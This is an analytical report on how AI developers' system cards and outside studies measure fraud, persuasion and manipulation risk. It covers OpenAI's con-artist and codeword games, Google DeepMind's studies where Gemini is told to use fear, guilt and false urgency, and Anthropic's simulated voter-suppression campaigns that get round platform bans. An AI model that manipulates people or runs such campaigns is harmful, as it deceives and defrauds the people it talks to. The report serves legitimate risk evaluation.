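Developers' system cards include more about whether a model will help with fraud than about how good its help would be. Phishing and scams usually fall under a broad category of harmful requests, and developers publish the share of those requests that the model handled safely. Coverage of persuasion has changed more over time. OpenAI used to test how persuasive its models were and publish the results, but in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. Google and Anthropic now report tests of manipulation or influence campaigns.

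### OpenAI's persuasion tests with people

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, originally covered persuasion alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each new model's risk on all four, and the highest rating became the model's overall rating. OpenAI wouldn't release a model rated high or above until safeguards had brought the rating down to medium.

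OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rates the model a medium risk overall because of persuasion. An internal advisory group considered GPT-4o a borderline medium risk for persuasion and a low risk for everything else.

The medium rating came from the tests of written text. OpenAI compared articles and chatbot conversations by GPT-4o with articles by professional writers, and measured how each changed people's opinions on political topics. The AI wasn't more persuasive overall, but it beat the human articles in three of 12 comparisons, which put it just over a threshold OpenAI had set in advance. The chatbots may have had an advantage because they could converse with people, while the writers only produced articles.

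OpenAI also tested how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was, partly because some of its red teamers worried that false claims would be more convincing when spoken with emotion. More than 3,800 people took part, all from US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe, presumably so that the study couldn't affect a close election. They either listened to a recording or had a conversation, with the AI or a person trying to persuade them, and OpenAI measured changes in which party they would prefer.

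OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice a low risk. The model's recordings shifted opinions 78% as much as human recordings did, and its conversations 65% as much as human conversations. Each percentage compares GPT-4o with people using the same format, so the lower figure for conversations doesn't mean that GPT-4o was less persuasive in them than in recordings. For example, if a human recording shifted opinions by 2 points and a human conversation by 4, GPT-4o's recording would have shifted them by about 1.6 points and its conversation by 2.6.

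A week later, the effect had almost disappeared, at 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI recordings. OpenAI played participants recordings of the opposing view to undo any influence, but only after the follow-up survey, so this can't explain why the effect faded. In the British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, by contrast, more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. People's party preferences may be harder to change for long than their views on a single policy.

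The card's rating also soon went out of date. In the same British experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was considerably more persuasive than the version from August 2024, the month OpenAI published the card.

In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI recognised that a model able to copy voices could make impersonation fraud more common, so it limited GPT-4o to a few preset voices and built a classifier to cut off any other. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation from the chosen voice. This helps protect against someone cloning the voice of a victim's daughter, but does little against a caller who claims to work for the victim's bank, because the victim doesn't know what that person should sound like. OpenAI didn't publish a score for how convincing GPT-4o would be in such a call.

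### Three cheaper tests

Surveying thousands of people for every release is slow and expensive. In its cards for o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5, which came out between December 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI relied on tests that it could repeat more easily:

- **ChangeMyView** uses posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The model writes a reply, and evaluators rate its persuasiveness alongside replies by people. The score is a percentile, so a model at 80 is rated above 80% of the human replies.
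- **MakeMePay** has one model play a con artist and another play someone with money to give away. It records how often the con artist gets a payment and how much.
- **MakeMeSay** has one model try to get another to say a secret codeword without using the word itself or revealing the aim. The score is the share of conversations in which it succeeds.

ChangeMyView is the only one of these tests that compares models with people. But its raters judge how persuasive a reply seems, which may differ from whether it would change the original poster's mind. The human replies come from ordinary forum users, so a high percentile doesn't show that a model is as persuasive as a professional. The test also leaves little room to measure further improvement once a model is rated above nearly all the human replies.

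MakeMePay is closer to a scam conversation than anything in the GPT-4o card, and it measures ability directly. Its weakness is that the target is simulated. As in Squire's furniture scam, the score depends on how suspicious the target is, so it is a poor guide to how many people would pay. The test is more useful for comparing two models as con artists against the same target.

MakeMeSay is further from real fraud because nobody loses anything by saying a codeword. But it requires a model to pursue a hidden goal over several messages, as a romance scammer must. A model that does well at the game could still be bad at maintaining a false identity for a month.

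In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) concluded that the model posed no significant increase in safety risk over existing models. It also reported that early testers found GPT-4.5 more natural to interact with. This benefits most users but would also help scammers, and a general statement about safety risk doesn't show how much it would help them.

### The April 2025 decision

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework less than two months after that card. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three tracked categories (biological and chemical capabilities, hacking, and AI self-improvement), which OpenAI measures at each major release. It also lists five research categories, such as long-range autonomy, for which the company is still developing tests.

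To be tracked, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could include the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
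- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

Persuasion fits some of these criteria badly. An influence operation might help swing an election, but it would be hard to show which votes it changed, and states ran such operations long before 2021. Most fraud falls far below the severity threshold. Each case is small, and even in total, Americans reported losing less than $1 billion to AI-enabled fraud in 2025.

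OpenAI planned to handle persuasion in three other ways: through the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave; by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying; and by investigating misuse of its products, including influence operations. All of these can reduce harm, but none would show whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one. The first two are rules for models and customers, and investigators can find misuse only after people have access to a model.

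That gap is the best argument against the decision. OpenAI could have stopped treating persuasion as a reason to delay a release and still published the scores. It already had the tests, and the results would have become more useful with each generation of models. The evidence on persuasion has also grown. Within about a year of the decision, models in the British experiments were more persuasive than champion debaters.

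There are reasonable arguments for leaving persuasion out of the tracked categories. A framework that covers every harm may give too little attention to the worst ones, and OpenAI's earlier tests measured changes in opinion, which are only loosely connected to what people do. OpenAI also reviews the categories periodically and can add new ones, but as of November 2026, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still has the same three.

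The framework does mention social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away access or information. Its definition of long-range autonomy includes social engineering as something a model might need to do during a larger operation such as a cyberattack. A model that was very good at deceiving employees could therefore matter to OpenAI as part of an attack on a company's network, but using the same skill to steal someone's savings wouldn't count as a tracked risk.

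### What OpenAI publishes now

Scores for safeguards have largely replaced those tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes tests on difficult conversations taken from real use, with an automated grader checking whether each reply breaks OpenAI's content policies. The card has no separate score for fraud. The nearest category is "nonviolent illicit behavior", which presumably covers fraud along with other crimes.

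The card is good at comparing generations. It gives scores for four earlier models and all three versions of GPT-5.6 in one table, and OpenAI cautions against comparing them with scores in older cards, because its policies, graders and test questions change. The problem is that the models score almost perfectly on nonviolent crime:

| Model | Replies that didn't break policy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99.0% |
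| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% |

These scores barely distinguish the models. If OpenAI scored each conversation once, the smallest set consistent with all five scores has about 300 conversations, of which GPT-5.6 Sol failed four and GPT-5.4 none. If two models were equally safe, all four failures would fall on the same model by chance about one time in eight (2 × (1/2)^4). OpenAI introduced these conversations because models were scoring close to the maximum on an easier set, and in this category they now score close to the maximum on the harder set too.

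OpenAI also estimated how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's policies in ordinary use. It had Sol write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, then counted the replies that broke the policies. The estimate for harassment was 8.6 per 100,000 replies. Only two kinds of content changed significantly from GPT-5.5: sexual content became more common, and bad responses about mental health became less common.

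This method has the advantage of using real requests, and it could in principle show whether a new model would produce more fraudulent content. But it would miss phishing emails that read like ordinary notes from HR. OpenAI also used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, which probably excludes careful fraudsters.

Fraud was slightly more visible by September, when the overview for GPT-6 Astra mentioned it. The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which neither the model's reply nor its actions break OpenAI's policies. Checking actions matters for fraud because an agent can send a fraudulent message as well as write it. OpenAI reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in all of these tests.

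However, the jailbreak tests leave out fraud. OpenAI compared how often different models could be tricked by a fixed set of adversarial prompts, which covered only biology, violence and hacking. Astra's resistance to these prompts may well carry over to fraud, since half of them came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra. Testing fraud directly would still be better, because a scammer can break a request into innocent parts more easily than someone asking for help with a weapon.

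### Google, Anthropic and xAI

Google has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI on persuasion. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses three misuse risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation. The manipulation section is the longest, at about 15 pages, against 12 for weapons and seven for hacking. It includes a comparison with Google's capability threshold and a part on external testing.

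The misuse safeguards part of Google's report covers hacking and weapons, with tests of resistance to jailbreaks for both, but has no heading for manipulation. Readers can therefore learn more from the report about Gemini's ability to manipulate people than about how well Google prevents others from using that ability. One possible explanation is that developers test safeguards most thoroughly where a model has reached or is close to a threshold.

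Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (FSF stands for Frontier Safety Framework) describes research on severe harm from manipulation as being at an early stage, and both Google's manipulation threshold and its assessment as exploratory. Google focuses on the outcomes of manipulation, such as financial loss or damage to democracy, so a deceptive technique matters mainly when it could cause a severe outcome. A model could therefore be useful for thousands of small frauds and still be below the threshold.

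Anthropic tests how capable its models are at influence operations and whether they refuse to take part. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a simulated influence campaign. It kept testing for influence operations in later releases, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on a new set of longer conversations about election integrity. Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline responses than Opus 4.8. Like OpenAI's scores, this result measures safeguards rather than ability.

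Safeguards don't always improve from one release to the next. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, although it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Safety instructions on Anthropic's website, claude.ai, improved the results for both. Developers who build on the model don't necessarily use those instructions, so a score from the website may overstate how safe the model is in software that a fraudster builds.

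In its August 2025 card for Grok 4, xAI reported results for both the consumer app and the developer version. Its jailbreak test of openly criminal requests, described earlier, is broader than OpenAI's, which covers only biology, violence and hacking.

The table below shows what each card covers. "Safeguards" means the developer tested whether the model would handle harmful requests safely, and "capability" means the developer tested how well the model could do the task.

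| Card | Phishing and scams | Persuasion and influence | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o (August 2024) | Safeguards against copying voices | Capability | Human writers and speakers |
| xAI, Grok 4 (August 2025) | Safeguards, as part of criminal requests | No result covered here | App and developer versions |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Safeguards, as part of malicious agent tasks | Influence operations; safeguards on elections | Opus 4.8 |
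| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Safeguards, as part of nonviolent crime | No section | Four earlier models |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Safeguards, including fraud by agents | No section | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Safeguards, as part of harmful requests | Influence operations | Mythos 5 and other Claude models |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Not among the misuse risks assessed | Capability | Google's threshold |

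The phishing and scams column contains no measure of capability. Most of the cards compare the model with an earlier one, so developers already run the same tests on successive models, but those tests measure how safely the models respond.

### Tests by Meta and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Meta published a phishing capability test in *CyberSecEval 3* in 2024, so a lack of methods doesn't explain the gap. Llama 3 405B and models from other developers held spear-phishing conversations with simulated victims, and another model graded how persuasive the attackers were. Meta concluded that Llama 3 405B could automate moderately persuasive spear phishing over several messages.

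Measuring ability was the right choice for Llama 3 because Meta released its weights, so users could remove its refusals. Testing several developers' models against the same victims made the scores comparable. However, the test couldn't measure how often real people would fall for the messages, and the grader could have given high scores to emails that seem persuasive to a language model. The results are more than two years old, so the test is useful mainly as an example of how to run one.

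In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models from China and the United States and sorted the results into zones. A model enters the yellow zone when it crosses an early-warning line and the red zone when the risk becomes intolerable. For persuasion and manipulation, most of the models were in the yellow zone because they influenced people effectively, and none was in the red zone.

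Zones are easy to understand, but they hide how much models improve. Two models can both be yellow even if one is much more persuasive, and a model near the line can change colour after a tiny improvement. OpenAI's old ratings had the same problem, since GPT-4o's text was rated "medium" by a narrow margin. Readers need the underlying scores as well as the category to track progress.

### When a card has no result

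A developer may test a model for fraud risks without publishing a score. More than 100 external red teamers tested GPT-4o for risks including fraudulent behaviour and impersonation. OpenAI used their findings to design some of its later tests and safeguards, but it published no overall fraud score.

A developer can also have a result that its card doesn't show separately. If 20 of the conversations in OpenAI's category for nonviolent crime are about phishing, OpenAI could calculate a phishing score from data it already has. Readers can't, so they don't know whether a model's few failures were all phishing emails or included none. Publishing the breakdown would take OpenAI very little work, though a score based on so few conversations would be noisy.

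Finally, the developer may not have run a test. This is hard for outsiders to confirm because companies rarely list the tests they decided against. It is reasonable to infer from the April 2025 decision that OpenAI no longer considers a persuasion capability test necessary for release, but people at the company may still measure persuasion. OpenAI could easily settle the question by stating in each system card which kinds of everyday misuse it tested, which it left out and why.

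### What outsiders can check

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* aimed to assess how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, not to evaluate the models. An audit like this can reveal that a developer has dropped a test or described it too vaguely for anyone to repeat, but finding unpublished results requires the developer's cooperation.

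Direct tests of the models by other researchers can fill some of the gaps. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, examines whether models will try to persuade someone of something harmful when told to. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in 35% of cases, while its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, almost never refused. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time.

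These figures measure willingness, so they don't show that Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the other two. But they add information missing from the developers' own reports. Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro's ability to manipulate people against a threshold for severe harm, but that assessment didn't show that the model had become much more willing to try. Outsiders found that GPT-5.1 usually refused, but OpenAI had by then stopped tracking how persuasive its models are when they comply.

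## What have Google's manipulation studies with people found?

Google DeepMind has tested how well Gemini 3 Pro can change what people believe and do, using more than 10,000 participants. Talking to the model usually changed more minds than reading one-sided arguments, most clearly about investments. Telling the model to use manipulative tactics made no clear difference in most comparisons. In a much smaller test at release, the company found no significant improvement over the previous model, but that test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

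### The harmful-manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, to a degree that would reasonably lead to severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. The definition refers to people who interact with the model, so it fits a chatbot that talks someone into a ruinous investment better than it fits a criminal who sends other people emails the model wrote.

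The threshold is exploratory and may change substantially, but a model that reaches it still needs a safety case before release, a documented argument that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A slightly lower alert threshold is meant to catch a model that might reach the main threshold before its next full assessment. The framework doesn't put a number on either threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the definition but recommends stronger security for the weights of models that meet it, including more protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It also introduces "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. These would suit fraud well, but so far they cover only weapons and a model's ability to evade human control. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the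 research group GovAI, welcomes the new levels but notes that the framework doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. A level for fraud would need to make that distinction, for example by specifying whether 10,000 people losing $500 each is significant or severe harm.

### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe nine experiments with 10,101 people. They ran one experiment on each of three topics (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three ways of learning:

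- **Cards:** they turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side.
- **Hidden goal:** they exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro. It had instructions to win them over to one side, but not to make up facts or deceive them.
- **Told to manipulate:** they had the same kind of conversation, but the model's instructions told it to use manipulative tactics.

The cards were persuasive too, so the experiments measure how much a conversation adds to written arguments. The model's total effect on opinion was probably larger. The results are therefore hard to compare with the earlier persuasion experiments, in which control groups typically read nothing relevant.

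After giving their final opinion, participants could act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate some of a small bonus ($3 in the US) to a fictitious civic group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 or £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to invest a bonus of $1 or £1 in the same way. They believed the investment could double or halve the bonus. In the health experiments, they compared two fictitious supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a short trial of one.

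The researchers counted people who started on the opposite side as switching if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Everyone else counted as having a firmer view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end, for example from 60 to 80. These measures are somewhat crude, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as switching but a move from 10 to 45 doesn't.

The counts in the paper's appendix give these percentages:

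| Topic and outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: firmer view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: firmer view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: firmer view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
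| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios, which can sound larger than they are. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In the finance experiments, 327 people switched sides and 175 didn't after talking to the model that was told to manipulate, compared with 153 and 282 after reading the cards. The odds ratio is

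(327 / 175) / (153 / 282) = 3.4,

although the share who switched didn't even double.

The effects were clearest in finance, including on whether people invested money. The researchers suggest that conversation may have helped people engage more deeply with the technical details than cards did. If so, some of the effect came from explaining the funds well, which isn't manipulation. Any bonus that participants invested also went into the strategy they had chosen, so they may have invested more often because they felt surer of their choice.

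On policy, the model changed beliefs and got more people to sign a petition than the cards did (about 40% compared with 34%), but the small difference in donations could be due to chance.

The health results differed from those on the other topics. When given only a hidden goal, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. This may be partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive. They were reviews by other users, whereas the finance cards gave analysts' opinions. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other topics, which the researchers think could be a side effect of its safeguards for medical subjects.

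### Differences between countries

People in India responded differently from people in the UK and the US. Across all topics and outcomes, 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US were significant, compared with five of the 12 between the UK and the US. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit money or agree to a next step, such as signing a petition, though fewer of them developed firmer views. Americans were more likely than Britons to develop firmer views on policy and to donate.

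These differences don't show that the model was more manipulative in one country than in another. The comparison pooled all three groups, including the people who only read cards. The researchers also adapted the material to each country, so Americans discussed subjects such as Medicaid work requirements, while Indians discussed subjects such as farm subsidies. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a test on British volunteers will predict what happens in India.

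### Do manipulative tactics predict success?

Akbulut and colleagues separately measured propensity, how often the model tried to manipulate people, and efficacy, how often people's beliefs or behaviour changed. To measure propensity, they had another model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and blaming an out-group.

The model used at least one of the tactics in 8.8% of its messages when it had only a hidden goal, and in 30.3% when it was told to manipulate. But 46% of people switched sides in one group and 49% in the other. The margin of error on that gap is about six points, so the extra tactics may have had no effect or may have raised the share who switched by as much as ten points.

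One likely explanation is that ordinary arguments produced most of the effect in both groups. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate people whom the model manipulated from people who were persuaded by a good argument.

The instruction to manipulate made a significant difference in three of the 12 comparisons across all topics. All three measured beliefs. Two were about whether people's views became firmer, one on finance and one on health, and the third was about whether people switched sides on health. The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, so we don't know whether the model used more of them in the health conversations or just argued more forcefully.

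The links between individual tactics and success were also mixed. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting, so this doesn't prove that guilt backfires. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory and didn't correct it for the number of relationships they tested.

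Counting tactics is difficult too. The model that counted them was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of mostly borderline cases. Experts and ordinary raters didn't agree with each other much either.

These results are a problem for tests that score only the text. Such a test would rate the model that was told to manipulate as more than three times as manipulative on policy topics, even though it changed few additional people's minds. It could also give a low manipulation score to a model that influences people without using any of the eight tactics. This matters for romance-baiting scams because most of their messages are friendly.

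Google DeepMind considers manipulation harmful even when it fails, because it interferes with a person's ability to reason. Counting manipulation attempts in a model's text is a reasonable way to measure that harm, but the counts depend on the conversation partner. Gemini used manipulative tactics about twice as often when another model played the participant as it did with real people.

### Could the release test have detected growth?

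Google DeepMind published an earlier, smaller study in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), when it released that model. In the study, 610 people in the UK either read cards or talked to a model that was told to persuade them and could use manipulative tactics. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better than the cards on most measures. The difference between the two models wasn't significant, and the results weren't close to the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the company saw no evidence that this made it more effective.

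Whether this rules out growth depends on the size of the groups. A test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the typical share of people who have the outcome and n is the number of people in each group. Of the 610 participants, 421 talked to a model and 189 read cards. This looks like three groups of roughly equal size, with about 210 people per model. If p is about 50%, the detectable difference is then 14 percentage points.

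The detectable difference is larger for switching sides, because only people who start on the opposite side can switch. If that is half of them, it is about 19 points. In the later policy experiments, the gap between reading cards and talking to a manipulative Gemini 3 Pro was 18 points. The release test would therefore probably have detected growth only if the new model had improved on the old one by about as much as a manipulative chatbot improves on a set of cards. If 421 people talked to each model instead, the two detectable differences would fall to about 10 and 14 points, and considerable growth could still go unnoticed.

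Reliably detecting a five-point rise in switching would take about 3,000 people per model. The later experiments had more than 3,000 participants per topic, but the only model they tested was Gemini 3 Pro, so they don't measure change from one model to another.

If each of four successive releases were four points more effective than the last, a test of this size would not clearly distinguish any release from the one before, but the fourth would be 16 points more effective than the original model.

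### Measurements since Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists more than a dozen newer Gemini models and variants, but they don't all require a new study with people. Under version 3.1 of the framework, the company does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the case for accepting its risks. It judges this by factors such as the model's size and general benchmark scores, and may run lighter versions of its risk tests.

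That approach saves money, but general benchmarks could miss a change in persuasiveness like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o.

In July 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was still the only model with a full report on Google DeepMind's frontier safety page. Gemini 4 Argon's October report also covers manipulation, but a fair comparison of the two models would require far more than 610 people and the same topics, cards and instructions for both.

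### How much carries over to fraud?

The finance experiments resemble the last stage of an investment scam. A model with a hidden goal steers someone towards a fund, and the person then decides whether to invest. The experiments are better evidence about fraud than an opinion survey because participants thought they could lose some of their bonus.

But British participants could lose at most 50 pence, and American participants 50 cents. Both funds also sounded like reasonable investments, so people who followed the model's advice weren't making an obvious mistake. Participants knew they were in a study and talking to an AI, whereas a scammer would normally pretend to be a friend or an adviser. Akbulut and colleagues couldn't ethically cause real losses, and they explained the deception afterwards.

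It isn't clear whether these limits make the model look more or less dangerous than it is. People are probably more careful with their savings than with a small bonus, and they may trust a platform that researchers have asked them to test. But a real scammer can lie about returns, choose vulnerable victims and spend months on each one, while the model had a single conversation with whoever signed up.

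Results also differed between topics, and if results on finance don't predict results on health, they may not predict how well a model would run a romance scam either. The researchers list companionship and romance among the settings that still need testing. They also didn't study using models to write deceptive content for someone else to send, so their results provide little evidence about phishing.

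*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, also cautions that behaviour in the experiments doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour. The company plans to study audio, video and models that can take actions. Audio would bring the tests closer to phone scams, in which victims have less time to think before they reply.

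## What does Anthropic's simulated influence campaign measure?

Google DeepMind's experiments measure how much one conversation with a model changes a person's mind. Someone running an influence operation also has to open accounts, plan weeks of posts, keep invented personas consistent and recover when a platform bans some of the accounts. Anthropic has tested these tasks since April 2026 by having its models run whole campaigns on simulated social media. Scores rose quickly, and by September one model was close to the maximum. This is good evidence that Claude models have become better at running a campaign, but it doesn't show whether the campaign would influence real people, because the audience is simulated too.

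### The first version

Anthropic introduced the test in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An imaginary operator gives the model an objective and tools for using mock social media platforms, and the model has to run the campaign from start to finish. The operator wants to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for one candidate in the voter suppression scenario, and to inflame divisions between social groups in the domestic polarization scenario. The mock platforms moderate content and create other obstacles.

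Each scenario had 70 success criteria, such as improving posts in response to engagement data. Anthropic ran each scenario nine times, three times at each of three levels of platform resistance, and reported the average share of criteria the model met. It used helpful-only versions of its models.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |
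| Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 57.1% | 46.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | 55.1% |

Mythos Preview met about 42 of the 70 criteria in the first scenario and 29 in the second. These counts don't measure how much of a propagandist's job it could do, because some criteria matter more than others. A campaign could meet most of them and still fail if the platforms banned all its accounts in the first week. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for most steps and couldn't manage a network of personas effectively by itself. Outside evaluators reached similar conclusions.

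Opus 4.8 came out seven weeks later and did much better in both scenarios, although Anthropic considered it weaker than Mythos Preview overall. A developer that skipped the test because the new model wasn't its most capable would have missed this improvement.

The improvement came almost entirely from how Opus 4.8 handled obstacles. Anthropic found that it was more persistent and recovered better from setbacks such as suspended accounts, while the quality of its posts was about the same. This fits the finding of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues that short political messages hardly get more persuasive once a model can write competently. A higher score on this test therefore isn't evidence that a model is more persuasive.

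Persistence could still matter a great deal to a propagandist, because replacing banned accounts is probably one of the main burdens of running a campaign. A model that handles bans well would reduce the human work. How much depends on whether real platforms are as easy to get around as the mock ones, which the test can't show.

### The redesign in July

For the release of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic made the test harder and more realistic because it judged that platforms' defences and propagandists' methods had become more sophisticated. In the new version, opening an account takes more steps, and the model can read replies to its posts. The operator may also change the campaign's objective partway through, which tests whether the model can adapt its plans.

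The difficulty levels also used to differ in how strongly the platforms resisted, but now differ in how many personas and platforms the campaign uses and how long it lasts. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three levels and reports the median score, out of 32 points, at the hardest level.

The table combines the scores from the July card for Opus 5 with those that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

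| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Domestic polarization (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Converting these scores to percentages and adding them to the first table would be misleading. The old percentages are averages over all difficulty levels, while the new scores are medians at the hardest level, and the tasks and criteria also differ. For voter suppression, Opus 5's 23.5 points are 73.4% of the maximum, almost exactly what Opus 4.8 got on the old test, which would look like no change. For polarization, Opus 5's 26 points are 81%, against 55% for Opus 4.8 on the old test, which would look like a very large increase.

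We can avoid this mistake because Anthropic also ran Opus 4.8 on the new test. Opus 5 scored modestly higher than Opus 4.8, by 2.5 points on voter suppression and 2 points on polarization.

Converting old scores with a formula would have been much less reliable than rerunning an older model on the new test. Opus 4.8 scored 18 percentage points higher on voter suppression than on polarization in the old test, but 9 points lower in the new one (66% against 75%). The redesign changed which scenario was harder, so no single formula could convert old scores into new ones. Rerunning an older model takes more work, since the full test involves 48 simulated campaigns (two scenarios, three levels and eight runs of each), and the developer has to keep a helpful-only version of the model.

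Scores rose in both tables. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the share of criteria met rose by 19 percentage points on voter suppression and 21 on polarization. From Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.1, scores rose by 8.5 and 4.5 points out of 32, respectively. We can't add these gains together or tell which period had faster growth, because there is no fixed conversion between points on the two tests.

Small differences between models may also be due to chance. The cards give medians for this test without a margin of error. If a model's scores typically varied by about 3 points from run to run (a standard deviation of 3), the margin of error on the difference between two medians of eight runs would be roughly 3.5 points. Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 would then be too small to rule out chance, though a lead in both scenarios is slightly better evidence than a lead in one. Mythos 5.1's lead over Mythos 5, at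 5.5 and 5 points, would be hard to explain by chance. Publishing all eight scores would show how much they vary.

### The two tiers

Anthropic uses the test to judge whether a model has reached a threshold in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which divides harmful manipulation into two tiers. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive operation from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships and exploit trust on its own, and to change people's beliefs over the long term without their knowing.

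Mythos 5.1's scores were in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive for two reasons.

The first was saturation. Mythos 5.1 scored 5.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on voter suppression and 5 points higher on polarization, which left it 2.5 and 3.5 points below the maximum. The scale therefore can't measure another improvement of the same size.

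The Tier 2 range also seems to start very close to scores that Anthropic had found reassuring. In July, Opus 5 scored 26 points on polarization, and Anthropic described it as "well below" the capability needed to run an autonomous operation. In September, a score of 28.5 on the same scenario was within the Tier 2 range. The gap on voter suppression was wider (23.5 against 29.5), so the overall judgement may still be reasonable. But if two or three points could decide whether a model reaches Tier 2, the test needs to measure differences of that size reliably.

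Anthropic's second reason was that Claude models play the social media users whom the campaign targets. Anthropic points out that Tier 2 depends partly on outcomes only people can experience, such as coming to trust the model or still holding a changed belief long after the conversation. A simulated user can write "I trust you", but we can't infer from that whether a person would have trusted the same account.

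This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos 5.1 has reached Tier 2, but it applies to every model tested. Even a high score can never establish that a model has reached the tier, although a low score can be evidence that it hasn't. If Anthropic always waited for conclusive evidence, it could keep calling the result inconclusive no matter how capable its models became.

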